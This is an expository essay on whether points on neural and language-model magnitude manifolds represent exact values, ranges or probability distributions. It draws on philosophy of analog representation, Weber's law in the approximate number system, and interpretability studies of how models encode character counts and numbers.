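# What a point on a neural magnitude manifold represents: an exact value, a range or a probability distribution

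## What are analog magnitudes and feature manifolds?

Brains and artificial neural networks often represent quantities such as number, length or duration by a state that changes in step with the quantity, much as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. Psychologists and philosophers call this an analog magnitude representation. When researchers plot a network's internal states as a quantity increases, the states for neighbouring values often lie next to each other and trace a curve, called a feature manifold. Estimates of the quantity read from a single point on the curve tend to be slightly wrong, and often more so for larger quantities. It is an open question whether such a point represents an exact value, a range of values or a probability distribution.

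In a made-up example, a language model is continuing a text whose lines have at most 66 characters. The current line has 60, and the next word needs eight more, counting the space, so the model should start a new line. A researcher reads the model's internal state at that moment and gets a count of 57, at which the word would just fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how a real model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, performs this task.

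Whether the state is wrong depends on what it represents. If it represents the line as holding exactly 57 characters, it is wrong by three. If it represents the line as holding somewhere from 52 to 62 characters, it is correct. If it represents a set of probabilities that peaks at 57, it is not obvious that "correct" and "wrong" apply to a single line. The reading of 57 and a misplaced line break are both compatible with all three possibilities.

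### Thermometers and ticking watches

*The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) describes every representational system as having vehicles, contents and an interpretation function. The vehicles do the representing, and the contents are what they represent. In a mercury thermometer, the vehicles are heights of mercury and the contents are temperatures. The interpretation function maps vehicles to contents, for instance 6 cm of mercury to 30 °C.

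According to Lee and colleagues, a thermometer is analog because of the rule behind that function. A taller column stands for a warmer temperature, so the order of the heights matches the order of the temperatures. They contrast this with a scrambled thermometer, which pairs the same hundred heights with the same hundred temperatures in no particular order. Someone with a list of the pairs could still use it, but nobody could tell from two columns alone which one stood for the warmer temperature, so they do not count it as analog.

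Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* defines analog representation in a way that allows for limited resolution. Some property P of the representation (the height of a thermometer's column) specifies a quantity Q (the temperature). P never falls as Q rises, and any rise in P means that Q has risen. But Q can change by less than some amount r, the resolution, without changing P. A thermometer whose column moved only in whole centimetres from 0 to 100 would have 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures, and it would still be analog. An analog representation therefore need not be continuous, although people often use "analog" and "continuous" interchangeably.

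The question of what one of those 101 heights represents also arises for a watch whose second hand ticks once a second, an example discussed in *Icons, Magnitudes, and Their Parts* (Maley, 2023). The hand stays on 15 while the time passes through 15.2 and 15.7 seconds. Perhaps all these times map onto the one hand position, and users of the watch treat them as near enough the same. Or perhaps the hand represents one thing, the whole set of times that includes 15 seconds. Maley finds the difference subtle and does not choose between the two readings. He does hold that resolution is a property of the representation and not of time itself, since a stopwatch that is accurate to a thousandth of a second represents the same thing as the ticking watch.

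Whether the position of a watch hand represents an exact time, a range or a probability distribution matters little, because makers and users can agree on how to read the dial. Nobody has yet agreed on how to read a brain or a language model, so the question matters more there.

### The approximate number system

The best-known biological case is the approximate number system (ANS), the capacity of humans and many other animals to estimate how many items there are without counting them. Clarke and Beck review the evidence for it in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*. Its characteristic feature is that it follows Weber's law, so how easily two quantities can be told apart depends on their ratio rather than their difference. For example, 8 and 10 are easier to tell apart than 10 and 12, though both pairs differ by two, while 10 is as easy to tell from 5 as from 20.

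Even infants show the pattern. In an experiment that Clarke and Beck describe, Xu and Spelke showed six-month-olds displays of 8 dots until they lost interest, then changed the number. The infants regained interest when shown 16 or 4 dots, but not 12. Infants who had got used to 16 dots regained interest at 32 or 8, but not 24. To keep adults from counting, Cordes and colleagues had them repeat a word such as "the" while pressing a button a set number of times. Their errors grew in proportion to the target number. Recordings from monkeys also fit the pattern. Neurons that respond most to seven items often fire for six or eight, and occasionally for five or nine.

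Discrimination gets worse smoothly as the ratio approaches 1:1, with no sharp cutoff. Clarke and Beck note that, in theory, people could tell 999 from 1000 slightly better than chance if they had enough trials.

Some researchers think that a system this inexact does not represent number at all. Núñez, for example, holds that basic competence with the number eight requires treating it as categorically different from seven, not just as probably different. Clarke and Beck reply that people routinely represent precise things imprecisely. Someone can want a glass of water without knowing any chemistry, and someone who thinks of Jones as being as heavy as an NFL linebacker represents his weight, just as someone who thinks of him as weighing 240 pounds does.

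The reply seems right, but it doesn't settle the harder question of how the ANS represents number. A person who glances at six coins might represent them as exactly six, as approximately six or as several (the examples are Clarke and Beck's), and Weber's law alone doesn't determine which.

### Activation vectors, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at a given token is a long list of numbers called the activation vector. If we treat these numbers as coordinates, the state is a point in a space with many dimensions.

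To see how the state varies with a quantity, researchers collect many inputs for which they know the true value. Write h(x) for the activation vector on input x, and n for the number of characters on the line so far. Then take the average for each count:

μₙ = the average of h(x) over all inputs x with count n.

If the state varies with the count in an orderly way, μ₅₇ lies close to μ₅₈ and farther from μ₉₀, and the averages trace a curve. That curve is the feature manifold. (When two quantities vary at once, the averages can trace a surface.) On any particular input the activation misses its average by some amount, so that

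h(x) = μₙ + ε(x).

The remainder ε(x) is noise in the vehicle, meaning that it varies between inputs with the same count. Much of it may still carry other information, such as the topic of the text. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies line-breaking in Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B. It projects the activations onto the few dimensions that matter for the task, then measures the size of the remainder as their root-mean-square distance from the average for their value.

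The height of a mercury column rises with the temperature. On a curve that bends through many dimensions, distance along the curve grows with the count, but any single coordinate may rise and then fall. Neurons that respond to the angle of a visual stimulus behave similarly, firing fastest at a preferred angle and more slowly on either side of it, and Maley counts them as analog too.

The 57 in the running example came from a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a quantity from activation vectors. A regression probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results to get one number. A classification probe gives each possible count a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues trained both kinds. The kind of probe determines whether the reading is a single number or a set of probabilities, regardless of whether the model represents an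 exact value or a range. A reading of 57 therefore doesn't show that the state represents exactly 57.

Nor does a successful probe show that the model makes any use of what the probe picks up. For that, researchers need an intervention: they change the activation in the middle of the computation and see what happens to the output. On a line of 60 characters they could subtract the average for 60 and add the average for 30,

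h′ = h − μ₆₀ + μ₃₀,

and leave the rest of the vector alone. If the model now carries on as though the line had room for several more words, the curve plays a part in how the model decides. Gurnee and colleagues changed where Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line with swaps of this kind.

Changing a manifold does not always change a model's accuracy much. Todd and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June, with offsets that ranged up to very large numbers. The model got 36.3% right. Probes found the starting month and the offset laid out on somewhat untidy circles. Further training made the circles neater and raised accuracy above 70%. But copying only the neater circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%, and copying a random set of directions of the same size did no better. Copying the 16 directions along which the two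 models differed most recovered most of the gain. The circles may well contribute to the original model's answers, but the intervention showed, as no probe could have, that making them neater was not enough to fix those answers.

### Vehicle, content and mode of presentation

In the running example, the vehicle is the activation vector, and the content is whatever the vector represents about the line. The content need not share the vehicle's properties. Gallistel and Gelman, for instance, argued that the ANS represents the real numbers, including irrational ones, partly because they took its underlying neural magnitudes to be continuous. Clarke and Beck, drawing on Laurence and Margolis, object that digital computers use continuous voltages to represent discrete values, and that a discrete symbol like √2 represents an irrational number.

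The line-breaking model could be like the computer. Its activation might fall halfway between μ₅₇ and μ₅₈, but no line holds 57.5 characters, and later layers might treat everything on one side of the midpoint as 57 and everything on the other side as 58. The activation would then represent only whole numbers, even if it varied smoothly. If later layers instead responded differently to the midpoint than to μ₅₇ or μ₅₈, there would be some reason to think that the midpoint represents 57.5, or perhaps "57 or 58".

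Noise in the vehicle is an equally poor guide to content. Suppose the model processes five different lines of 60 characters, and a probe gives 57, 60, 62, 59 and 61. Each state could still represent an exact count, with four of the five wrong, just as a careless clerk can write down exact figures that are mistaken. Conversely, a vehicle with almost no noise can represent a range, as a warning light does if it reliably comes on whenever a line has between 50 and 59 characters.

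The separation between vehicle and content can be taken too far. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, argues that magnitude perception often has both analog vehicles and analog contents, and that the vehicles help to ground the contents. If he is right, the layout of a manifold should be some evidence about what its points represent, but it is unlikely to be enough. Lee and colleagues imagine a spy tapping out a message in Morse code and a geologist tapping to describe a pattern of seismic waves. The taps could sound exactly alike and still represent different things in different ways. We could ask the spy and the geologist which code they were using, but for a network the evidence has to come from how later layers use the vector, or from what training shaped the vector to track.

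A mode of presentation is the way a representation presents a thing, as distinct from the thing itself. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but astronomers had to discover that they name the same planet. Clarke and Beck use this notion to explain how the ANS differs from counting. They say both represent numbers, just as analog and digital watches both represent the time, but the ANS does so under a mode of presentation that reflects its imprecision. A language model might likewise represent 57 in two ways, with the numeral "57" in a prompt and with a point on its character-count curve.

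This makes "the state represents 57 imprecisely" ambiguous. It can mean that the state represents exactly 57, but crudely, in which case the state is wrong if the line has 60 characters. It can also mean that the state represents something less specific than 57, in which case it may be right about the same line.

### Noise, imprecision, vagueness and uncertainty

Words such as "imprecise", "fuzzy" and "approximate" can refer to at least four things, and switching between these meanings leads to mistakes in arguments about magnitude representation.

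Noise, as above, is variation in the vehicle while the represented quantity stays the same. It is a property of many states taken together, so a single activation vector, which has a definite location, is not noisy on its own.

A single state can have imprecise content, which is content compatible with more than one exact value. "Between 50 and 59 characters" is imprecise even though its limits are sharp. Philosophers call a less specific property a determinable and the more specific versions of it determinates. Red is a determinable, and scarlet and crimson are two of its determinates. Whatever is scarlet is red, nothing is scarlet and crimson all over, and anything red must be some particular shade of red. Similarly, having between 50 and 59 characters is a determinable, and having exactly 57 is one of its determinates. A line always has some exact count, but a state could attribute only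 the determinable to it, and would then be equally correct for a line of 55 characters or 57.

A character count can't be more specific than a whole number, such as 57. Durations and lengths may have no such limit. To represent a duration exactly, a state would have to single out one value from a continuum, which is much more demanding than singling out one count from 150.

Content is vague when it has borderline cases, where it is unsettled whether a value fits. "About 57 characters" is vague because it is not clear whether a line of 60 characters makes it false, and more careful counting would not help. A representation can also be imprecise without being vague. "Between 50 and 59 characters" covers ten values, but the edges of the range are sharp, so a line of 60 plainly makes it false.

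Uncertainty is different when the state itself represents it, because the content then includes how likely the various values are, as a weather forecast includes a 70% chance of rain. A system can be unreliable without representing its own unreliability. If a network does represent its uncertainty, something in its state must stand for it, and we would expect that to differ between an easy line and a hard one even when the best estimate is 57 for both.

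Noise may well be why a system has one of the other three. An engineer who knew that the vehicle varied by several characters would have good reason to build a system that represents ranges or probabilities. Training might arrive at the same solution, but the presence of noise does not show that it has.

### The candidate contents

Clarke and Beck ask whether the ANS represents natural, rational or real numbers, and they deliberately leave open what form its contents take. They name four options for what it might represent: precise numbers, such as 7; precise numbers with a confidence estimate attached, which they credit to Halberda (2016), in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation*; numerical intervals, such as 5 to 9, for which they cite Ball; or probability distributions over numerical intervals.

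All four possibilities apply to the line-breaking model. Position along the curve would be enough to represent a precise number. A confidence estimate needs another feature of the state, such as the length of the vector. An interval needs a width, which could be fixed for each position or vary from case to case. A distribution needs enough structure in the state to determine a probability for every count, or at least a rule that generates those probabilities from a few features.

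Gurnee and colleagues describe the model's estimate as the nearest point on the curve, with the length of the projected activation as the model's confidence, and also as the probability distribution produced by 150 probes, one for each count. They present these descriptions as complementary views of the same object. That is reasonable for the vehicle, where a researcher can use whichever description suits the task. But as accounts of content the descriptions conflict, because they give the state different accuracy conditions, which are the requirements the world must meet for the state to be correct.

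Clarke and Beck's list has no separate entry for vagueness. An interval from 5 to 9 has sharp limits, but "approximately six", which they mention elsewhere as a way of representing number, presumably does not. The three main readings to test are therefore the exact-value reading, with or without a confidence estimate; the range reading, with sharp or vague edges; and the distribution reading.

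## Why does error grow with magnitude, and how does a manifold show it?

Weber's law describes decisions, and two different internal scales would produce it. On one scale, the values are evenly spaced and the noise grows with the quantity. On the other, the noise is constant but the values get closer together as the quantity grows. Researchers have struggled to tell from behaviour which scale people and animals use. This should be easier to tell in a network, because researchers can measure the spacing and the noise of its activations separately.

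### Even spacing and growing noise

On a linear scale, the internal value for n items is n on average. The hypothesis of scalar variability adds that the spread of the internal values is a constant fraction of n:

spread(n) = w × n.

The constant w is the Weber fraction. If w is 0.10, the internal values for 10 items have a standard deviation of 1, and those for 60 items have a standard deviation of 6.

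Suppose someone sees a items on the left and b items on the right, and picks the side with the larger internal value. Assume that the two values vary independently and follow normal distributions. The difference between them is a − b on average. Variances of independent quantities add, so the spread of the difference is √((wa)² + (wb)²), or w√(a² + b²). Dividing the average difference by its spread gives a measure of discriminability:

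d′ = |a − b| / (w√(a² + b²)).

The person makes a mistake when noise reverses the sign of the difference. The proportion of correct answers is therefore Φ(d′), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Doubling both a and b leaves d′ unchanged, so accuracy depends only on their ratio, which is Weber's law.

With w = 0.10, the formula gives about 94% correct for 8 against 10, 90% for 10 against 12, and 50.3% for 999 against 1000. An experimenter would need roughly 125,000 trials for 50.3% to be two standard errors above chance.

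Some studies instead define the Weber fraction as a discrimination threshold, the relative difference that people can detect with a chosen accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the two definitions nearly agree. With w = 0.10, people would be 75% correct when comparing 10 with 11, a difference of 10%. Requiring higher accuracy would give a larger fraction for the same person. Park and Starns (2015), in *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined*, estimated w for 110 students from their accuracy at comparing arrays of dots. The median was 0.16, and individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.41.

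### Constant noise on a logarithmic scale

Dehaene (2007), in *Symbols and quantities in parietal cortex*, prefers a model in which the internal value for n items is the logarithm of n on average, with a spread of w for every n. The average difference between two internal values is then ln(a/b), and its spread is √2 × w, so that

d′ = |ln(a/b)| / (√2 × w).

This also depends only on the ratio. The two models differ very little in the accuracy they predict, as the results for w = 0.10 show:

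| Comparison | Linear scale, growing noise | Logarithmic scale, constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 against 10 | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 10 against 11 | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 10 against 12 | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 999 against 1000 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The two models agree because their formulas are nearly the same when a and b are close. If m is the average of a and b, ln(a/b) is approximately (a − b)/m, and √(a² + b²) is approximately √2 × m, so both formulas reduce to |a − b| / (√2 × w × m). The formulas differ more when the ratio is large, but almost every answer is then correct. With w = 0.20, the models predict 98.7% and 99.3% correct answers for 5 against 10.

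The remaining difference between the linear and logarithmic scales is the shape of the error distribution. Suppose w is 0.20 and the true number is 50. On the linear scale, one standard deviation either way gives an estimate of 40 or 60. On the logarithmic scale it gives about 41 or 61, so overestimates extend slightly further from 50 than underestimates do. Detecting this asymmetry would take a lot of clean data.

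### Tasks that might separate the models

Response times provide more information. Park and Starns analysed the times from their experiment with a diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. On a linear scale, 12 dots against 9 and 21 against 18 provide the same average evidence, a difference of three. The second pair is noisier, so its evidence should reach a boundary sooner, and more often the wrong one, making answers faster and less accurate. Answers to the second pair were less accurate (76% correct, compared with 85% for the first) but slower (538 milliseconds, compared with 526).

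Park and Starns conclude that only the logarithmic model fits both accuracy and speed. Their argument assumes that the decision process doesn't divide each difference by the expected noise. If it did, larger pairs would provide weaker evidence, and answers would slow down on a linear scale too. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* describes another analysis of response times, which led instead to a power-law scale with noise whose variance grows in step with its mean.

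Nieder and Miller recorded from number-sensitive neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they viewed one to five items. On a linear axis, the neurons' response curves were lopsided and differed in width. On a logarithmic axis, they fitted normal curves of the same width. In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, Dehaene took this as evidence that the mental number line is logarithmic, but he acknowledged that a power function fitted only slightly worse.

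Dehaene reports that Gallistel, who favours the linear model, replied that a neuron would have exactly the same lopsided response curve if it detected its preferred number as well as possible from a linear scale with noise that grows with magnitude. Dehaene answers that this postulates another scale behind the neurons, and that one could keep postulating scales forever. That seems a fair complaint about simplicity, but it does not rule out an earlier linear stage. Dehaene's own theory includes neurons that add up activity before other neurons respond to particular numbers.

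Arithmetic might also help show whether the internal scale is linear or logarithmic. Adding two positions on a logarithmic scale multiplies the numbers, as on a slide rule, so sums and differences are easier to compute on a linear scale. If an animal subtracts well, that is some evidence for a linear scale, unless its brain converts the logarithms back before subtracting. Asking people to mark a quantity's place on a line has a similar weakness, because the marks depend on how people turn an internal value into a position. *More linear than log?* reports that a linear model mostly fitted the marks of children aged three to five better, but questions whether the task reliably tests the internal scale.

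### Error that grows more slowly

Both models assume that the spread is proportional to the quantity, but sometimes it isn't. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reanalysed several datasets, including one that psychologists had cited as a textbook case of scalar variability, in which two rats had to press a lever a target number of times. The spread grew roughly as the square root of the target, with fitted exponents of 0.48 and 0.55, whereas scalar variability requires 1. In an older experiment they cite, two people estimated quantities of 10 to 400 dots, and the exponents were 0.75 and 0.71. Other datasets show proportional growth, so Testolin and McClelland conclude that the pattern depends on the task and the stimuli.

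If each press adds an independent error with standard deviation s, the variance after n presses is n × s², so the spread grows as a square root, s√n. With s = 0.5, the spread is 2 after 16 presses and 4 after 64. It only doubles when the count quadruples because many of the small errors cancel out. For the spread to grow in proportion to the count, the errors within a trial must not cancel, as when every step is 10% too long on one trial and 10% too short on the next.

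Random firing in neurons does not automatically produce Weber's law either. Under Poisson firing, a common idealisation, the variance of a neuron's spike count equals its mean. If the mean count is k × n, its standard deviation is √(kn), which is an error of √(n/k) in units of n. The error again grows with the square root of n, not in proportion to n. Shouval, Agarwal and Gavornik (2012), in *What does Weber's law tell us about spike statistics?*, asked which firing statistics would give proportional growth, and described the physiological basis of the law as unknown.

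### From noise on a curve to errors in a count

On a feature manifold, we can state the two models in terms of distances. Let x(n) be the smooth curve through the average activations μₙ, where x is a point in activation space, not an input. The curve's speed, |x′(n)|, is the distance it covers per unit increase in n. For whole-number counts, we can use the distance between neighbouring averages instead.

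Suppose noise moves an activation along the curve by a typical distance σ, and a readout returns the count whose place on the curve is nearest. Where the curve covers |x′(n)| per count, a displacement of σ changes the reading by σ/|x′(n)| counts:

spread(n) ≈ σ / |x′(n)|.

On a logarithmic curve, distance along the curve grows as c × ln(n), so the speed, or distance per character, is c/n. Noise of size σ along the curve therefore gives a spread of (σ/c) × n, where σ/c is the Weber fraction, w. With c = 20 and σ = 2, w is 0.10. At n = 20, the speed is 1 and the spread is 2 characters. At n = 60, the speed is 1/3 and the same noise gives a spread of 6 characters.

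If the line-breaking model in the running example had this curve, reading a 60-character line as 57 would be an ordinary error. Three characters is half a standard deviation, and about 62% of 60-character lines would have readings at least that far off.

The noise can also vary along the curve. If σ(n) is the size of the noise at n, the spread of the readings is approximately σ(n)/|x′(n)|, the ratio of noise to speed. Many combinations give Weber's law. For example, the noise can grow as n while the speed stays constant, the speed can fall as 1/n while the noise stays constant, or the noise can grow as √n while the speed falls as 1/√n. Errors in the readings reveal only the ratio, so we can learn little about either the noise or the speed from behaviour.

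Researchers can therefore easily test a network for the wrong thing. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli (2026) put 26 numbers between 1 and 1000 into five carrier sentences and measured how far the activations for each number scattered around their average. The spacing was roughly logarithmic in all three models. Cacioli modelled the scatter for a number n as proportional to n^α and took α = 1 as the prediction of scalar variability. Along the main magnitude direction, α was −0.19 and −0.21 in two instruction-tuned models and about −0.09 in a base model, so the scatter shrank slightly as the numbers grew. Cacioli concluded that language models share the geometry of biological magnitude systems but not their noise.

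However, the prediction of α = 1 comes from the linear model. The logarithmic model predicts α = 0. On a logarithmic curve, noise proportional to n would make the spread of readings grow as n², much faster than under Weber's law. With the measured α of −0.19 and logarithmic spacing, the spread in units of n would grow as about n^0.81, or 6.5 times from 10 to 100 instead of 10 times. Error would therefore still grow with magnitude, but less than proportionally. This estimate is rough because it uses only five sentences per number and assumes a readout that nobody tested.

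### Fisher information

The rule that spread is noise divided by speed is a special case of a result in statistics. Let p(h|n) be the probability density of activation h when the true quantity is n. The Fisher information is

J(n) = the average of (d ln p(h|n) / dn)² over activations h produced by n.

It measures how sharply the probability of the observed activations changes when n changes slightly. If the noise is normal, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction and at every n, then

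J(n) = |x′(n)|² / σ².

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives this formula for σ = 1 and describes the information as the squared speed of the curve. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased readout, meaning one that is right on average for each n, has a spread of at least 1/√J(n), which here is σ/|x′(n)|. The nearest-point readout comes close to this limit when the noise is small.

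A biased readout can have a smaller spread than an unbiased one. A readout that always returned 57 would have no spread. One that moved every reading halfway towards 40 would halve the spread, but would give 50 on average for lines of 60. It would not discriminate between 60 and 61 any better, because their average readings would also be half as far apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the corresponding limit on fine discrimination holds for both biased and unbiased readouts.

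Noise is rarely the same in every direction. Suppose each extra character moves the activation by one unit along two coordinates, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. If the noise in the two coordinates is independent, their information adds, so J = 1/1 + 1/9 and the smallest possible spread is 0.95. A readout must rely mostly on the less noisy coordinate to reach this minimum. One that averages the two coordinates has a spread of 1.58, about two thirds larger, from the same activations. When noise in different directions is correlated, the general formula is J = x′ᵀΣ⁻¹x′, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the noise.

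Fisher information describes only small changes in n, so it can miss confusions between distant values. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated codes in which 30 evenly spaced values lay along a straight line, a bent line or a fold. The length of the curve and the noise stayed the same, so the Fisher information did too. But on the fold, distant values lay close together in space, and noise could carry an activation across the gap. If the character-count curve folded back so that 90 lay near 57, the reading for an occasional line would be wrong by more than thirty characters, and no local measure of speed would reveal the problem.

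### Why small numbers may get more of the curve

If space on a curve is limited, giving more to some numbers leaves less for others. According to the efficient-coding argument, common values should get more. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider codes that maximise mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the activation reduces uncertainty about a quantity.

A simple version of the argument assumes a curve of length L with a small, constant noise. A stretch that is hardly ever used is wasted, and a heavily used stretch crams many occasions into a space where noise confuses them. The information is greatest when activations fall equally often on every stretch of the same length. If p(n) is how often n occurs, that requires

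|x′(n)| = L × p(n).

When frequency falls as 1/n, speed also falls as 1/n, so distance along the curve grows as log n. Over the range from 1 to 100, the numbers from 1 to 10 take up half the curve's length, compared with an eleventh if the numbers were evenly spaced.

The result depends on the exponent. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) states that the optimal scale is logarithmic only if frequency follows a power law with exponent −1. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) counted about six million mentions of integers from 1 to 1000 in web text and found that frequency fell as n^−0.77. Cacioli considers that close enough to give approximately logarithmic compression. But the approximation is rough. By the simple formula above, the spread would grow as n^0.77, a 35-fold increase from 10 to 1000, while Weber's law requires a 100-fold increase.

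The best speed also depends on what the system optimises. If it minimises the average squared error instead of maximising information, the best speed is proportional to the cube root of p(n), and frequencies of 1/n no longer give a logarithmic curve. If it minimises the squared error relative to n, those frequencies give a logarithmic curve again.

The monkey data don't fit the argument neatly. Dehaene notes that the monkeys saw one to five items about equally often in training, so a linear code would have suited the task best, yet their scale was compressed. The compression may reflect the numbers that monkeys and their ancestors encountered outside the laboratory, but the recordings can't confirm that.

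The efficient-coding argument may not favour logarithmic spacing for character counts. In text with a fixed line width, nearly every line passes through the low counts on its way to the high ones, so a count of 50 is about as common as 10. Large counts become rarer only because some texts have narrow lines and some lines end early. Efficient coding would therefore predict fairly even spacing up to the common line widths and tighter spacing beyond them.

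### Noise in a network that repeats itself

A person who sees the same dots twice may have a different neural response each time, but a language model with fixed weights should produce the same activations whenever it processes the same text. The noise in the model's representation of a quantity must therefore come mostly from differences between inputs that share that quantity.

The main source of spread is context, such as the words and topic of a line. If the model counts by adding up estimated token lengths, its mistakes may also differ from line to line. Independent mistakes would make the spread grow roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, for the same reason as with the rats' lever presses. Mistakes in the same direction, such as underestimating the length of every long word in a technical passage, would add up faster.

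The scatter that Cacioli measured across five sentences is variation of this kind, since each sentence stated its number outright. Subtracting the average effect of each sentence moved the exponent for scatter in the full activation space from about −0.04 to about −0.007, close to the zero expected for constant noise. Cacioli calls the scatter a proxy for variability, not a direct measure of random noise. It was largest for the numbers that are most common in text, perhaps because they appear in more varied contexts.

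Context can affect the reading through interference. A model has to store many features in the same space, and their directions may overlap. Suppose a feature for legal text has a strength of 10, and its direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the direction of the character-count curve. The feature then pushes the activation one unit along the curve. On the logarithmic curve described earlier, that shifts the reading by one character at a count of 20 and by three characters at a count of 60. A readout that also detected legal text could subtract the shift.

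Limited numerical precision adds a little to the spread. Computers often store activations in 16-bit formats, which round each number, and hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different sum. Rounding seems unlikely to account for much of the spread, because in Cacioli's study of geometry, results from two 16-bit formats with different precision correlated at 0.9999 or higher in every layer checked.

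Finally, a language model usually chooses its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. It might break a line on one run and continue it on the next, although its activations up to that point were identical. This variation arises after the state that represents the count, so it contributes nothing to the spread of points on the manifold. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes it. (A sampled token does become part of the input for later steps, and from then on the activations differ as well.)

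Human responses require a similar distinction, between noise in the internal estimate and noise in the motor response. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* compared models of how people estimate numbers. Models with both kinds of noise captured the variability in people's responses better than a model with only a constant amount of motor noise.

### Why one point has no spread of its own

Spread can only be measured over a population of points. Suppose the readings for 60-character lines average 57 for prose and 63 for computer code, each with a standard deviation of 2. An equal mixture of the two has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of about 3.6. An activation from a prose line belongs to both the prose population and the mixed one, so whether its spread is 2 or 3.6 depends on which inputs the researcher groups together.

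It also needs a readout, and readouts differ for reasons mostly unrelated to the representation. Among Park and Starns's students, those who required more evidence before answering tended to have lower Weber fractions, so some of the differences in Weber fraction reflected caution rather than the precision of an internal scale. Halberda's interpretation of the spread as a signal of confidence is a separate claim about the content of the representation.

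It is possible to calculate a spread from a single activation with enough further assumptions. Given the curve, the noise and how common each count is, Bayes' rule says how probable each count is in light of the activation:

p(n|h) ∝ p(h|n) × p(n).

Suppose the activation lies at x(57) on the logarithmic curve with c = 20, and nearby counts are equally common. The probability distribution over counts then has a standard deviation of about 3 characters if σ is 1 and about 6 if σ is 2. The activation's position is the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot use it to determine σ. Another feature of the vector, such as its length, might vary with the noise, but a researcher would have to compare many activations to establish that.

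## Do language models represent magnitudes imprecisely?

If a prompt contains the numeral "57", a language model can copy the exact number. But ordinary text doesn't state how many characters the current line has, so the model must estimate that from the tokens. Researchers have found magnitude curves for both stated and estimated quantities. For numerals, they have also found codes that preserve every digit.

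### Distances between numbers

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli applied four methods from research on human perception to language models. Cacioli compared distances between activations, asked the models which of two quantities was larger, checked how the spacing of activations changes as quantities grow, and changed the activations to measure the effect on the models' answers.

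Cacioli's main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each processed sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity" with 26 different numbers, from 1 to 10 in steps of one and then in wider steps up to 1000. Cacioli also used 19 durations, from one second to one year, and 14 distances, from one metre to 1000 km.

For each of the 325 pairs of the 26 numbers, Cacioli measured the distance between the two numbers' average activations, then compared the order of these distances with the order that each scale predicts. For example, 500 and 700 are farther apart than 10 and 100 on a linear scale (200 versus 90), but on a logarithmic scale 10 and 100 are about seven times as far apart as 500 and 700.

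The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of model, domain (number, time or distance) and layer, counting only the last 16 layers of each model. Correlations with the logarithmic prediction ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, they were 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear prediction. The logarithmic scale also fitted better in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and in the base version of Llama. The base version had not been trained to follow instructions, so the compression arises while the model learns to predict text.

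The logarithm of the number explained 55–63% of the variation in distance. Digit count could also have affected the distances, since larger numbers have more digits, but it explained only 8–15%. Nouns as common as the numbers showed no such ordering.

These results are stronger evidence that the models compress magnitudes than that the compression is logarithmic. A power law fitted durations better than a logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers and 4 of Mistral's, and Cacioli notes that any smooth compression would produce similar correlations. Compression alone does not make a representation imprecise, because errors depend on noise as well as on the spacing between representations.

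### Logarithmic or linear?

Other researchers had already disagreed about the scale. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) argued that it is compressed. They put numbers close to powers of ten into prompts that invited the model to repeat them, then projected the activations onto a single line using two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the true numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which the activations covary most with the true numbers.

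Compression is measured by β, the factor by which the gaps between numbers grow from one power of ten to the next. β is 10 if the numbers are evenly spaced, because each gap is ten times the last, and 1 if they are on a logarithmic scale, where the gaps are equal. PCA gave estimates from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models, and PLS gave estimates from 1.15 to 14.87. For Mistral-7B, β was 1.05 with PCA and 14.87 with PLS, although the PLS estimate is very uncertain and comes from a different layer. PCA also ordered the numbers poorly in one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

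*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) is on the other side of the dispute, though its results are compatible with a logarithmic scale. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, and trained probes to read the numbers from the activations. All the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number, because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable regression. The paper therefore did not find, as Cacioli says it did, that a linear target suited the probes better than a logarithmic one. It found that the logarithm could be read linearly, as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

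Even if a probe recovered the raw number, the scale could still be compressed, because numbers along a curve in many dimensions can be spaced differently in different directions. Suppose the activation for n has two coordinates, 10 × ln(n) and n/100. Between 1 and 1000, the first coordinate covers 69 units and the second covers 10. PCA would mostly pick up the first coordinate and show roughly logarithmic spacing. A probe could recover n by multiplying the second coordinate by 100.

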